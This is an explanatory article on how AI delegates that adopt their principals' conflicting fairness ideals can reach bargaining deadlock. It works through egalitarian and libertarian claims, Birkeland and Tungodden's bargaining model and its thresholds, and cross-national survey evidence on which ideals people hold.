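# Bargaining breakdown between AI agents that carry their principals' conflicting ideas of fairness

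## Fairness ideals, claims and AI delegates

Bargaining between two AI agents that represent different people or organisations breaks down, or deadlocks, when the agents stop without a deal even though one would have left both sides with more money. Hidden information, bluffing and disagreement about fairness can all cause deadlock. People who have produced something together often disagree about who deserves what, and an agent that bargains for one of them may adopt that person's view.

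Suppose Anna and Ben make goods for a joint venture. Anna makes 100 units that sell for $2.50 each, and Ben makes 25 that sell for $30 each, so Anna brings in $250 and Ben $750. Neither controls the price of their product. Each then sends an AI agent to negotiate how to divide the $1,000, and if the agents fail to agree, Anna and Ben both get nothing. The proportions come from *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013), which gives the example of two executives bargaining over a bonus, one whose business is exposed to the price of oil and one whose business is exposed to the price of aluminium.

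### Three ideals and the claims they produce

A fairness ideal is a rule for what share of a joint product each party ought to get. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) put three prominent ones into formulas in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*. In the notation used here, q is what a person chose to put in, a is the return on each unit of it, which is set by luck, and X is the joint product, so X = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂. With Anna as person 1, X is divided under the three ideals as follows.

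| Ideal | Anna's award | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | X / 2 | $500 | $500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | X · q₁ / (q₁ + q₂) | $800 | $200 |
| Libertarian | a₁q₁ | $250 | $750 |

The choice between these formulas depends on which causes of income a person should answer for. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, use the term "responsibility cut" for the line between the causes that count and those that don't. A strict egalitarian counts none of them, a liberal egalitarian counts only what people chose or controlled, and a libertarian counts them all, including lucky prices. Anna could argue that she did four-fifths of the work and that the prices were luck. Ben could answer that buyers paid $750 for his goods and that Anna has no claim to money she did not bring in. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, found substantial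 support for rival views of this kind in many countries.

An entitlement claim, written s, is the share a party believes is rightly its own in a particular case. If Anna is a liberal egalitarian and Ben is a libertarian, her claim is s = 0.80 and his is s = 0.75. Together they claim $1,550 out of $1,000. These claims are incompatible because they add up to more than the whole, so no division can meet both.

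People with different ideals do not always make incompatible claims. The next table gives the sum of the two claims for each pair of ideals.

| | Ben strict egalitarian | Ben liberal egalitarian | Ben libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna strict egalitarian | $1,000 | $700 | $1,250 |
| Anna liberal egalitarian | $1,300 | $1,000 | $1,550 |
| Anna libertarian | $750 | $450 | $1,000 |

Claims exceed the whole only when Anna's ideal gives her more than Ben's ideal would. If Anna and Ben swap ideals, their claims fall short of the whole by the same amount. A libertarian Anna asks for $250, a liberal egalitarian Ben asks for $200, and nobody claims the remaining $550. Birkeland and Tungodden believe that such low claims are relatively rare in real life, because people tend to find fair whatever benefits themselves. Psychologists and economists call this self-serving bias. The stronger it is, the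 more often a difference in ideals will lead to claims that exceed the whole.

Two people with the same fairness ideal can still claim different amounts. Suppose Anna earned $300 through effort and $100 through luck, and Ben earned $100 through effort and $500 through luck. A proportional rule like the one in the first table gives Anna $750, three-quarters of the total, because she earned three-quarters of the effort income. Luhan and colleagues use a different rule, under which each party keeps the income it is responsible for and the two split the rest equally. That gives Anna $600 and Ben $400. If Anna uses the first rule and Ben the second, their claims add up to $1,150 when only $1,000 is available, even though they agree on the principle. Hardly anyone picked the proportional version in Luhan and colleagues' questionnaires, so this kind of clash may be uncommon.

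### The weight a person gives to fairness

Ben may sincerely believe he is due $750 and still take $50 rather than nothing, or he may turn down $600. His choice depends on his weight on fairness, β, which expresses how much money a party would give up to avoid an unfair division. At β = 0, he cares only about money. As β grows, his lowest acceptable share, the smallest he prefers to no deal, rises toward his claim.

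Incompatible claims therefore make deadlock possible but not certain. If Anna will take $400 or more and Ben $450 or more, they have $150 of room to bargain over, and both will feel somewhat cheated. If their limits are $600 and $500, no division works. The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Birkeland and Tungodden quote, thought that people with opposing norms could compromise if they "pour some water in their wine" and let self-interest override honour. A low β represents this willingness to compromise.

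An outsider cannot easily tell the ideal from the weight. Cappelen and colleagues had 96 students at a Norwegian business school produce income and then propose how to divide it with a partner who had no power to refuse. In their model a person proposes to keep

y* = m + γX/β

where m is the amount that the person's ideal awards and γ is the weight on money. Suppose that Anna had this power over the $1,000 and kept $900. She could be a liberal egalitarian who takes $100 more than her due, with β ten times γ. She could equally be a strict egalitarian with β only 2.5 times γ, or a libertarian who cares less still. The same choice fits all three descriptions. In the experiment, 75 of the 96 students offered their partner less than any of the ideals required, and the researchers could not usefully sort individuals by ideal. They estimated instead how ideals and weights were spread over the whole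 group, using repeated choices in situations where the ideals gave different answers.

### Principals, delegates and value learning

A principal is the person or organisation an agent bargains for. The term comes from agency law, and *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) applies it to AI. Someone who hands a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle to an AI agent gives it private information and the authority to bind them. A human agent in that position has duties to the principal, including loyalty, confidentiality and staying within the authority granted.

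A delegate is an AI agent that bargains and can close deals on a principal's behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares delegates with AI advisors and coaches, which leave the decision to the person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows full delegation on a small scale. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let copies of its model Claude trade their belongings for them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to their principals for approval. Consumer products are approaching full delegation. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), people in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million agents with Meta's Muse in the first month and a half after its launch, and one user had Muse negotiate a lower subscription price by phone. Meta says that Muse checks with users before it makes a purchase,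 so it is not a full delegate for those transactions.

Anna's delegate might demand $800 simply because she told it to. Otherwise, someone has to build a system that works out what she thinks is fair. This is a task for value learning, in which an AI system infers a person's values from choices, statements or other data. A common approach starts with a range of values the person might hold, computes how probable each would make the observed behaviour, and puts more confidence in those that fit it well. Uncertainty about preferences usually remains, and *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) lists it as a subject of alignment research, along with proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins that a system may pursue instead of what its user wants. In bargaining, the system has to learn both the ideal and the weight, and a delegate that had only seen Anna keep $900 would face the same puzzle as the Norwegian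 researchers. Statements can help. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes and the answers shaped the agent's instructions, but the interviews dealt mainly with goods, prices and negotiating style, which reveal little about a person's principles.

The principal's role also matters. *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game* (Telle and Tjøtta, 2023) uses a game in which a spectator faces two stakeholders with unequal sums and decides how much to move from one to the other. The spectator has no share in the division, but a stakeholder's own money depends on it, which leaves room for self-serving bias. Anna might award more to the harder worker when she judges strangers, then favor another rule when she is the one who worked less. A delegate that learned from her judgments as a spectator could therefore make a different claim from one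 that had watched her bargain.

### Deadlock over fairness and deadlock over information

Suppose Anna and Ben care only about money, but each has another use for the goods, worth $300 to Anna and $200 to Ben, so neither will sell for less. Any division that gives Anna between $300 and $800 leaves both better off than no deal. Ben's delegate says it cannot accept less than $750. Anna's delegate takes this for a bluff and holds out for $400, and time runs out. Hidden information caused this deadlock, which would have ended at once if both delegates had known the true limits.

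Delegates have good reason to hide their principals' limits. Liu tested delegates against a scripted counterparty that offers exactly the principal's limit once it learns it. A simple rule-based agent that bargained carefully won on average 70 percent of the surplus available above the limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the agent's share fell to zero. The script is harsher than today's language-model negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. But secrecy leaves each side guessing how far it can push, and pushing too far can end the talks. Another of Liu's rule-based agents never conceded anything, and the counterparty walked out in 97 percent of scenarios, although an acceptable agreement existed in 90 percent of them. Delay can also destroy value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets out to measure this loss in bargaining between firms in a supply chain.

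Disclosure does not resolve a deadlock over fairness. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing less than $1,100. Anna wants at least $600 because she regards less as an insult to her work, and Ben wants at least $500 for reasons of his own. Even if their delegates open the accounts, reveal both limits and explain both principles, no division will satisfy them both. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, also separates disagreement about fairness from missing information, and notes that different notions of fairness can block cooperation even when all payoffs are transparent. One side might favour the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative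 AI*, trained artificial players that knew each other's rewards in full, and some of these players still failed to cooperate because they followed incompatible norms.

Real negotiations mix the two. Even when everyone can see the pot and who contributed what, β stays private, and a party can exaggerate it. Birkeland and Tungodden show that a party strongly attached to a fairness view that favours it can get a larger share when the parties reach an agreement, which gives parties a motive to feign such an attachment. When Ben's delegate insists that anything below $750 would be unjust, Anna's delegate cannot tell whether this is a sincere conviction or a tactic, and a researcher who sees only the breakdown will also have trouble telling.

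### Why conflict needs asymmetry

If Anna and Ben instead each make 50 units and each unit sells for $10, all three ideals lead to an equal split of the $1,000. Strict egalitarians always split equally, liberal egalitarians do so here because the two put in equal amounts, and libertarians do so because each brought in $500. The two claims therefore add up to exactly $1,000, whichever of these ideals Anna and Ben each hold.

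The experiment of Cappelen and colleagues shows which differences divide which ideals. Participants invested 100 or 200 Norwegian kroner in a game, or nothing, and a random draw decided whether an investment doubled or quadrupled. Applied to some of the possible cases, the formulas award Anna these amounts in kroner:

| Anna invests | Ben invests | Joint product | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
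|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 200, doubled | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 100, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 600 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 200, doubled | 100, quadrupled | 800 | 400 | 533 | 400 |
| 200, quadrupled | 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |

Liberal egalitarians and libertarians agree when luck is equal, and only libertarians depart from an equal split when investments are equal. In the fourth row, Anna's larger investment and Ben's better luck cancel out, so the strict egalitarian and the libertarian both favor an equal split.

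Stastny and colleagues use game theory to make a more general version of the point. A two-player game is symmetric if swapping the players' payoffs in any attainable pair gives a pair that is also attainable. If one outcome gives payoffs of 3 and 2 and another gives 2 and 3, tossing a fair coin between them treats the players alike, and every impartial standard, meaning one that ignores who is who, recommends it. If the outcomes instead give 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, impartial standards can disagree, because the first has the larger total and the second is better for the player who gets least.

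Bargaining results are consistent with the formulas. In an experiment that Birkeland and Tungodden report, all 15 pairs with the same output and the same price split the money equally, and only one needed more than five rounds of offers. Among 97 pairs that differed in output or price, 22 needed more than five rounds. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, though, and slow bargaining is not the same as deadlock. Partners with identical output can also still disagree, because people base claims on custom, need or what they received last time as well.

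How often delegates' claims would conflict depends on how unequal the contributions are, which ideals the principals hold, and whether each principal holds the ideal that favours them. Training delegates to copy their principals' views of fairness could raise or lower the rate of deadlock. Copying can create new conflicts, because a delegate bargaining only for money would accept any division better than no deal. It can also give two delegates a common standard when their principals share one. The net effect depends in part on how delegates bargain without being taught a view of fairness.

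## When conflicting claims leave no possible deal

Anna claims $800 of the $1,000 and Ben claims $750. They can still make a deal if they will accept at least $550 less in total than they claim. Birkeland and Tungodden's bargaining model shows exactly when no such deal is possible. They wrote it for people, but an AI agent that copied its principal's claim and the weight its principal puts on fairness would face the same limits.

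### The lowest share a party will accept

The model treats the money as a whole of size 1 and gives each party a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the party likes better. A party that receives the share x and claims the share s has utility

u = x − β(x − s)²

The first term is the share of the money. The second is a penalty for unfairness, equal to β times the square of the distance between the share and the claim. If Anna claims 0.80 and gets $500, a share of 0.50, the distance is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.09β. At β = 1 her utility is 0.41, so she dislikes the division but prefers it to no deal, which has a utility of zero in the model. At β = 8 the penalty is 0.72 and her utility is −0.22, so she rejects the deal.

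Her lowest acceptable share is the point where the money and the penalty cancel out. To find it, set u = 0 and write g for the gap s − x. This gives βg² + g − s = 0, a quadratic equation whose positive solution is g = (√(1 + 4βs) − 1) / (2β). Subtracting the gap from the claim gives

lowest acceptable share = s + (1 − √(1 + 4βs)) / (2β)

At β = 0 the formula does not apply, but the answer is simple: any positive amount beats no deal. It is often easier to start from an offer and ask how much weight on fairness a person needs in order to refuse it. A share x is the lowest acceptable one when

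β = x / (s − x)²

Anna therefore refuses $500 once her β exceeds 0.5 / 0.09, or about 5.6. She refuses $700 only if it exceeds 70.

The next table applies the formula to Anna's claim of $800 and Ben's of $750, with the same β for both.

| β | Anna's lowest acceptable amount | Ben's lowest acceptable amount | Money left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $275 | $250 | $475 |
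| 4 | $461 | $424 | $115 |
| 8 | $540 | $500 | none ($40 short) |
| 20 | $623 | $580 | none ($203 short) |

These limits are shares, so they do not depend on how much money is at stake. If Anna's β is 8, she refuses $530,000 out of a million as readily as $530 out of a thousand, which is hard to believe of most people. Birkeland and Tungodden assume that the parties are indifferent to risk, and note that experimental studies with small stakes commonly do the same. The model is probably more reliable for small disputes than for large ones.

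### Enough weight on both sides rules out every deal

Birkeland and Tungodden show in Proposition 1 that if two claims add up to more than the whole, there are weights β₁ and β₂ at or above which no deal is possible. They call the result principled disagreement.

The proof relies on a party's lowest acceptable share rising steadily with β and getting arbitrarily close to its claim. Anna's and Ben's claims add up to 0.55 more than the whole. If each would give up less than half of that excess, 0.275, their concessions cannot close the gap. Anna would give up exactly 0.275 at a β of 6.9, where her lowest acceptable share is 0.525, and Ben would at a β of 6.3, where his is 0.475. When each party's β is above its threshold, their lowest acceptable shares add up to more than the $1,000 available.

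A deal is impossible only when both parties put enough weight on fairness. Anna will always take the division she considers fair, however strongly she feels, so a deal exists if Ben will accept the $200 it gives him. By the second formula, he will accept it whenever his β is 0.66 or less. Likewise, a deal always exists if Anna's β is 0.83 or less, because she then accepts the $250 that Ben thinks she deserves.

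A deal always exists when the claims add up to exactly the whole, whatever the weights (Proposition 2). If each party receives its claim, neither suffers any penalty, so each has utility s, which is more than zero. For example, if Anna and Ben are both libertarians with β = 8, they can agree on any division that gives Anna between $125 and $500, including the $250 that both consider fair. As the weights rise, this range shrinks, and in the limit only the fair division remains.

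Proposition 2 does not guarantee a deal between two liberal egalitarians who claim $750 and $400 because they apply the same ideal by different rules. But their claims exceed the available money by only $150, and if both had the same β, it would have to reach about 86 before no deal was possible.

Neither result depends on the exact utility function. Birkeland and Tungodden prove both for any continuous function that meets three conditions:

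- Utility rises with the party's share up to its claim, and a heavier weight lowers the utility of any share that differs from the claim.
- The party strictly prefers its fair share to no deal, and likes no deal at least as much as a deal that gives it nothing.
- Its lowest acceptable share rises continuously with β and approaches the claim.

The third condition does most of the work in Proposition 1, and it is also the easiest to doubt.

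### The nine pairs of claims

Anna and Ben can each hold one of three ideals, which makes nine pairs of claims, as in Birkeland and Tungodden's example. The next table uses β = 8 for everyone and shows the money left after each party receives its lowest acceptable amount. Those lowest amounts are in brackets, and all amounts are rounded.

| | Ben strict egalitarian ($305) | Ben liberal egalitarian ($92) | Ben libertarian ($500) |
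|---|---|---|---|
| Anna strict egalitarian ($305) | $390 | $603 | $195 |
| Anna liberal egalitarian ($540) | $155 | $367 | none ($40 short) |
| Anna libertarian ($125) | $570 | $783 | $375 |

Only one pair has no possible deal. Birkeland and Tungodden work through this pair, with claims of 0.80 and 0.75 and limits of 0.54 and 0.50, and conclude that for reasonable weights the model predicts disagreement between people with incompatible views. Their example does not support such a broad conclusion, because two other incompatible pairs leave $195 and $155 to bargain over at the same β.

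Finding the β at which the two limits add up to exactly 1 gives a threshold for each incompatible pair.

| Anna's claim | Ben's claim | Excess over the whole | Common β above which no deal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 (liberal egalitarian) | $750 (libertarian) | $550 | 6.6 |
| $800 (liberal egalitarian) | $500 (strict egalitarian) | $300 | 21.8 |
| $500 (strict egalitarian) | $750 (libertarian) | $250 | 31.6 |

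All three thresholds are close to 2/e², where e is the excess as a share of the whole, and the formula is exact when the two claims are equal. Halving the excess therefore roughly quadruples the weight on fairness needed to block a deal. The lowest threshold, 6.6, falls between the two average weights that Birkeland and Tungodden take from other experiments, 6.0 and 7.7. The prediction for the pair furthest apart could therefore be a deal or no deal, depending on which average is used. For the other two pairs, a deal would be impossible only if people put far more weight on fairness than average.

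Unequal weights can partly offset each other. In *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, each party claims three-quarters of the money. If one party's weight is β = 7, a deal is possible until the other's passes about 9.2, and Birkeland shows that no deal is possible at 10.

The thresholds also depend on squaring the distance. If the penalty were instead proportional to the shortfall, b(s − x), the lowest acceptable share would be bs / (1 + b), and the common weight needed to block a deal would be 1/e, or about 1.8, 3.3 and 4 for the three pairs. Proposition 1 would still hold, but the pair with the smallest excess would need only about twice the weight of the pair with the largest, instead of nearly five times. The ranking of the pairs is therefore more reliable than the gaps between their thresholds.

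### What a strong claim wins when a deal exists

When a deal is possible, the parties still have to agree on one division. Birkeland and Tungodden predict that division with the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains relative to no deal. Under this solution, two parties that care only about money split equally.

An agent that puts more weight on fairness can move the split closer to its claim. Suppose Ben has β = 0 and Anna claims $800. The solution gives her $600 if her β is 1 and $717 if it is 8, and her amount approaches $800 as her β grows further. Ben accepts because he prefers any amount to nothing.

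The product is largest when one more dollar for Anna would raise her utility by the same percentage as it lowers Ben's. If her weight β goes up while she is getting less than her claim, her utility from the current division falls, and an extra dollar raises it by more because it also reduces a heavier penalty. Her percentage gain now exceeds Ben's percentage loss, so the product grows if money moves to her. A larger claim has the same effect. This is why, in Proposition 5, a party that is getting less than its claim wins a larger share if its claim or its weight increases, as long as a deal still exists.

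Proposition 3 applies when two parties each claim more than half. If one party's claim and weight (β) are both at least as large as the other's, and at least one of them is larger, that party gets the larger share. With β = 4 for both, Anna claims $800 and gets $518, while Ben claims $750 and gets $482. If Ben's β doubles to 8, he gets $520 and Anna gets $480. The proposition does not cover this second case because Anna has the larger claim and Ben has the larger weight, and in general either party could then get the larger share.

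Ben's gain of $38 comes with a risk, whether his conviction is real or exaggerated. If Anna's β stays at 4, a higher β earns Ben more money until it passes about 12, after which no deal is possible and both get nothing. Greater bargaining power can't prevent this, since it only affects which of the acceptable divisions the parties choose.

Compatible claims have a milder effect on the result. The solution then lies between an equal split and the division both parties consider fair (Proposition 4). If Anna and Ben are both liberal egalitarians with β = 8, Anna gets $766, a little less than the $800 that both think she deserves.

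### If no deal also feels unfair

All these numbers are based on the assumption that failing to reach a deal is worth exactly zero to a party, however large its claim and however much it cares about fairness. Birkeland and Tungodden explain this as the parties carrying on as if the bargaining had never happened. They admit that the assumption is open to dispute, and that failing to reach a deal might feel worse to someone with a large claim or strong convictions.

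The assumption matters. Suppose Anna also finds it unfair to go home with nothing after doing four-fifths of the work, and her penalty applies to that outcome too. No deal is then worth −βs² to her, the same as a deal that gives her nothing. Any positive amount up to $800 is better because it brings more money and a smaller penalty, so her lowest acceptable share is zero at every β. If both parties apply the penalty to having no deal, deadlock over fairness cannot happen in the model.

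Even a small penalty on no deal can ensure that a deal is possible. If no deal carries a fraction k of the full penalty, a party's lowest acceptable share never rises above s(1 − √k), however large β becomes. For Anna and Ben, these two upper limits add up to no more than the whole once k reaches about 0.13. They can therefore always find a deal if leaving with nothing bothers them at least about an eighth as much as agreeing to nothing.

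Experiments show that many people treat an unfair deal differently from no deal. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2004) summarises numerous experiments in which responders were very likely to refuse less than 20 percent. People who applied the full penalty to no deal would accept those offers. But the players in the standard game have not earned the money they divide. Someone whose work goes unpaid when talks fail may well see the failure as an injustice, and deadlock would then be rarer than the thresholds suggest.

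A good alternative lowers the threshold instead. If Anna and Ben could each get $100 elsewhere, the threshold for their claims of $800 and $750 would fall from 6.6 to about 5.3.

### If the parties do not know each other's limits

In the earlier version of the model, Birkeland assumes that each party knows the other's utility function. Propositions 1 and 2 hold without this assumption, because whether a deal exists depends on the parties' true limits, not on who knows them. The predictions about who gets more do depend on it, because Ben can gain from strong convictions only if Anna can tell that he has them.

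*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) studies the problem of private limits in a general form. Two players must decide which of them gets a dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. Neither knows how much the other dislikes risk, and therefore how much the other dislikes no deal compared with a lottery for the dollar. Both know, however, that they would each prefer a fair lottery to no deal. Van Damme and Lang prove that any procedure that treats the players alike and always reaches an efficient agreement must give each the same chance of getting the dollar, whatever their attitudes to risk.

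The argument is simplest when one player's dislike of no deal reveals nothing about the other's. If a procedure always ends in a deal, players can overstate how acceptable no deal would be without ever having to live with it. If the procedure gave more to players who said they could easily walk away, everyone would say so. Van Damme and Lang show that the result still holds when the two players' dislikes are related, as long as every combination of dislikes is possible and the utilities of the best available agreements lie on a straight line.

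Their model does not include β, which affects both how a party values each division and how it compares a division to having no deal. The simple version of the argument still applies to fixed divisions of money. Anyone who gets less than their claim wants more, whatever their β, so a procedure that always reached a deal could not award extra money based on a β that nobody can check. For strong convictions to win Ben more money, bargaining must sometimes fail, so that people with weaker convictions have something to lose by imitating him.

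The problem is harder when the parties cannot be sure that any deal exists. Van Damme and Lang contrast their model with Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 model of trade between a buyer and a seller, where the best outcome is sometimes not to trade. No procedure in that model always produces the efficient result while giving both sides a reason to take part and tell the truth. Anna and Ben are in a similar position if they cannot be sure their weights leave room for a deal, so they could lose some possible deals.

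Private information can also delay agreement. Kohler (2012), in *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, models three rounds of bargaining in which one party does not know whether the other is self-interested or envious. Agreement takes longer when the parties use offers and refusals to signal or find out which.

A stronger concern for fairness can also shorten delays. *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information* (Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2013) uses the same squared penalty but applies it to only one party, who thinks an equal split is fair. The other party wants only money, and neither knows how impatient the other is. They always reach agreement, though sometimes after a delay. In an example where annual discount rates range from 4 to 32 percent, the longest delay falls from 50 days to 32 as the weight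 on fairness rises from 0.1 to 1. The fair-minded party becomes more willing to settle near an equal split, and the selfish party has less to gain by holding out. Only one party in this model makes a fairness claim, so the model does not cover conflicting claims like Anna's and Ben's.

Proposition 2 guarantees that a deal exists when people's claims are compatible, but not that they will reach it immediately. In *Time-varying fairness concerns, delay, and disagreement in bargaining*, Karagözoğlu and Keskin (2018) let the weight on fairness decline as a deadline approaches and find that even parties with compatible views may not agree immediately. A party that expects its opponent to care less about fairness later has a reason to wait.

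### If people do not mind getting more than their due

Squaring the distance also means that a share above the claim brings the same penalty as one equally far below it. Once the weight β reaches 1 / (1 − s)², a party would turn down the whole sum. A strict egalitarian would do so at β = 4, and at β = 8 they would refuse anything above $820.

Some people refuse generous offers. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues ran an ultimatum game over 20 tokens at Sichuan University in Chengdu, with groups of three students in each role. Each responding group decided in advance whether to accept or refuse each possible offer, and more than half of the groups refused some offers above 10 tokens. The researchers filmed the discussions and found that the main reason was concern for the other side, but some groups had not expected such high offers or disliked certain numbers. Individuals who decided alone and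 unobserved behaved the same way. In other experiments the researchers review, the share of people who refused both low and high offers was 5 percent in an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, 9 percent among 1,035 German newspaper readers, 41 percent among 355 members of a Dutch panel, and 56 percent among participants in the Russian republics of Tatarstan and Sakha.

For many people, the model probably overstates this reluctance. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles that used a different model, in which the penalty is proportional to the difference between the two parties' payoffs. The average penalty per dollar of difference was 0.467 for having less than the other person and 0.331 for having more. Someone with the average penalty for having more would get $669 worth of utility from taking the entire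 $1,000 and would not refuse it. But the estimates varied widely between people and between studies, so this average is consistent with a minority who do refuse.

Removing the penalty for shares above a party's claim does not change the thresholds for deadlock, because the lowest share a party will accept is below its claim. The Nash solution is more sensitive to this change. Birkeland warns that a penalty on only one side of the claim, combined with different ideas of fairness, could produce more than one solution.

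When both parties claim little, the penalty for getting too much can stop them from dividing all the money. If Anna, a libertarian, claims $250 and Ben, a liberal egalitarian, claims $200, then at β = 8 she refuses anything above $500 and he refuses anything above $433, which leaves $67 that neither will take. They can still agree if they leave it undivided, which the model allows.

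## Which fairness ideals people hold

Claims as far apart as Anna's $800 and Ben's $750 arise only from certain combinations of ideals, so how often they occur depends on how common each ideal is. Economists have estimated this by having people divide money they have a stake in, divide money between strangers, or answer questions about imaginary cases. The estimates differ, partly because the methods measure different things.

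### Norwegian students dividing their own money

Cappelen and colleagues gave each of their 96 students 300 kroner in credits, then worth about $50. Each student knew whether their own investments would double or quadruple, decided how much to invest in each of two games, and kept the rest. All but 11 invested the full amount. They then saw what their partner in each game had invested and at what return, and proposed how to divide the total the two investments had produced. The researchers paid each student according to one randomly chosen proposal, either the student's own or the partner's, from one of the two games, so a generous proposal could reduce the student's earnings.

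The researchers lost one pair to a software fault, which left 190 decisions. The partners had made the same investment at the same return in 44 of them. Only their investments differed in 50, only their returns differed in 54, and both differed in 42.

On average, the students offered their partners 27 percent of the money. They offered nothing in 31 percent of decisions and exactly half in 27 percent. The evidence of which ideals they held is in how their offers changed with circumstances, not in these figures. A student who offers more to partners who invested more, but no more to partners with better luck, behaves like a liberal egalitarian even if every offer is low. The average offer does not distinguish between ideals, because any ideal that two partners share implies an average of 50 percent. If the ideal awards Anna 80 percent, for example, she should offer Ben 20 percent and he should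 offer her 80.

To estimate the share of students who held each ideal, the researchers added a random element to their model of how people weigh money against fairness, and assumed that each student held the same ideal in both games. They then looked for the mix of ideals and weights that made the students' proposals most probable.

| Ideal | Estimated share | Standard error | Approximate 95 percent range |
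|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 43.5% | 9.0 points | 26–61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 38.1% | 8.8 points | 21–55% |
| Libertarian | 18.4% | 6.6 points | 5–31% |

A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples of this size, and the ranges extend about two standard errors in each direction. The ranges are wide: libertarians could make up anywhere from a twentieth to almost a third of such students, and the data do not show whether strict or liberal egalitarians are more common. Cappelen and colleagues note that most students, the liberal egalitarians and libertarians together, cared about what their partner had invested. The estimated share of these students is 56.5 percent, but the range is 39 to 74 percent, so they may not be a majority.

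The evidence that all three ideals exist is much stronger. When the researchers removed libertarians from the model, the observed proposals became about half a million times less probable. Removing either of the other ideals made them more than a trillion times less probable. The estimated share of students holding each ideal moved by no more than a few percentage points when the researchers changed the formula for the fairness penalty or dropped the 11 students who had held money back. The researchers also found little sign that students picked whichever ideal paid them best.

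However, the model allows only three fairness ideals, so a student who thought that lucky investors deserved a small premium would still be counted as one of the three types.

### Americans and Norwegians dividing strangers' money

A spectator with nothing to gain can choose the division that seems fair, so researchers do not have to separate the spectator's idea of fairness from self-interest. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) used this method with nationally representative samples of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. Each spectator made one decision about two online workers who had done the same task. One worker had provisionally received $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move money between them. The workers did not know who was ahead, and the spectators did not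 know where the workers lived.

The researchers randomly varied why one worker was ahead. For some spectators a lottery had picked the winner, and for others the more productive worker had won. A third group also faced a lottery result, but if they moved money, the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker gained.

Spectator studies usually replace the liberal egalitarian with the meritocrat, who accepts inequality that reflects performance but not inequality that reflects luck. The two ideals overlap, but performance depends on talent as well as choice, and a liberal egalitarian may regard talent as luck. The meritocrat's ideal is also less exact, because it allows any share above half for the better worker, whereas the liberal egalitarian formula gives Anna exactly $800.

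Because each spectator decided only once, the researchers could not identify anyone's ideal individually. They compared groups instead:

- **Egalitarians** are the share of spectators who split the money equally even when the winner had been more productive.
- **Libertarians** are the share who left a lottery winner with all $6.
- **Meritocrats** are the increase in the share who favored the winner when productivity replaced the lottery.

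When a lottery decided who got the money, 53.5 percent of Americans and 78.4 percent of Norwegians split it equally. When productivity decided, 15.3 percent of Americans and 35.6 percent of Norwegians did. An estimated 15.3 percent of Americans were egalitarians, 37.5 percent meritocrats and 29.4 percent libertarians. For Norwegians, the estimates were 35.6, 42.5 and 13.8 percent. The rest fitted none of these types.

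The Norwegian shares are close to those of the business students, and each falls within the corresponding range in the table above. It is encouraging that such different methods agree, but the ranges are so wide that many other results would also have fit. The American share of egalitarians, however, falls outside its range.

Nationality mattered more than politics in how much inequality people accepted. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used a Gini coefficient to measure the inequality that spectators chose. For two people, this is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so it is 0 for an equal split and 1 when one person gets everything. The average was 0.43 among Americans and 0.24 among Norwegians. Norwegian conservatives, at 0.32, accepted less inequality than American non-conservatives, at 0.40. In the United States, men accepted more inequality than women, and people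 with more education responded more strongly to differences in productivity.

Many spectators also accepted a smaller total payout for the sake of fairness. When transferring money between the workers was wasteful, an equal split left each with $2 and destroyed a third of the original $6, yet 58.1 percent of Americans and 76.0 percent of Norwegians chose it. A party that rejects an unfair deal also gives up money for fairness, but the money is its own, and parties may be less willing to do that.

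### Sixty countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, a project that Almås and colleagues began in 2018, more than 65,000 people in 60 countries made choices of this kind. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the results in September 2026. Worldwide, the source of inequality affected choices much more than the cost of redistribution did. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality caused by luck is fair.

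The meritocratic view was most common in the West. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a 2026 news release about the study, it prevailed mainly in democracies that were richer, more equal and more individualistic. Most people in China and India, by contrast, opposed redistributing gains from chance. Norwegians chose the least inequality of any nationality, and Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* places China at the opposite end.

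Given these results, the findings from Norwegian students can't be assumed to hold in other countries. A delegate that assumed a typical principal wanted to even out differences caused by luck would often be right in Oslo but wrong in Beijing. The findings are also more informative about disputes over windfalls than over effort, because people around the world disagree less about rewarding performance.

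### Wealthy people and future managers

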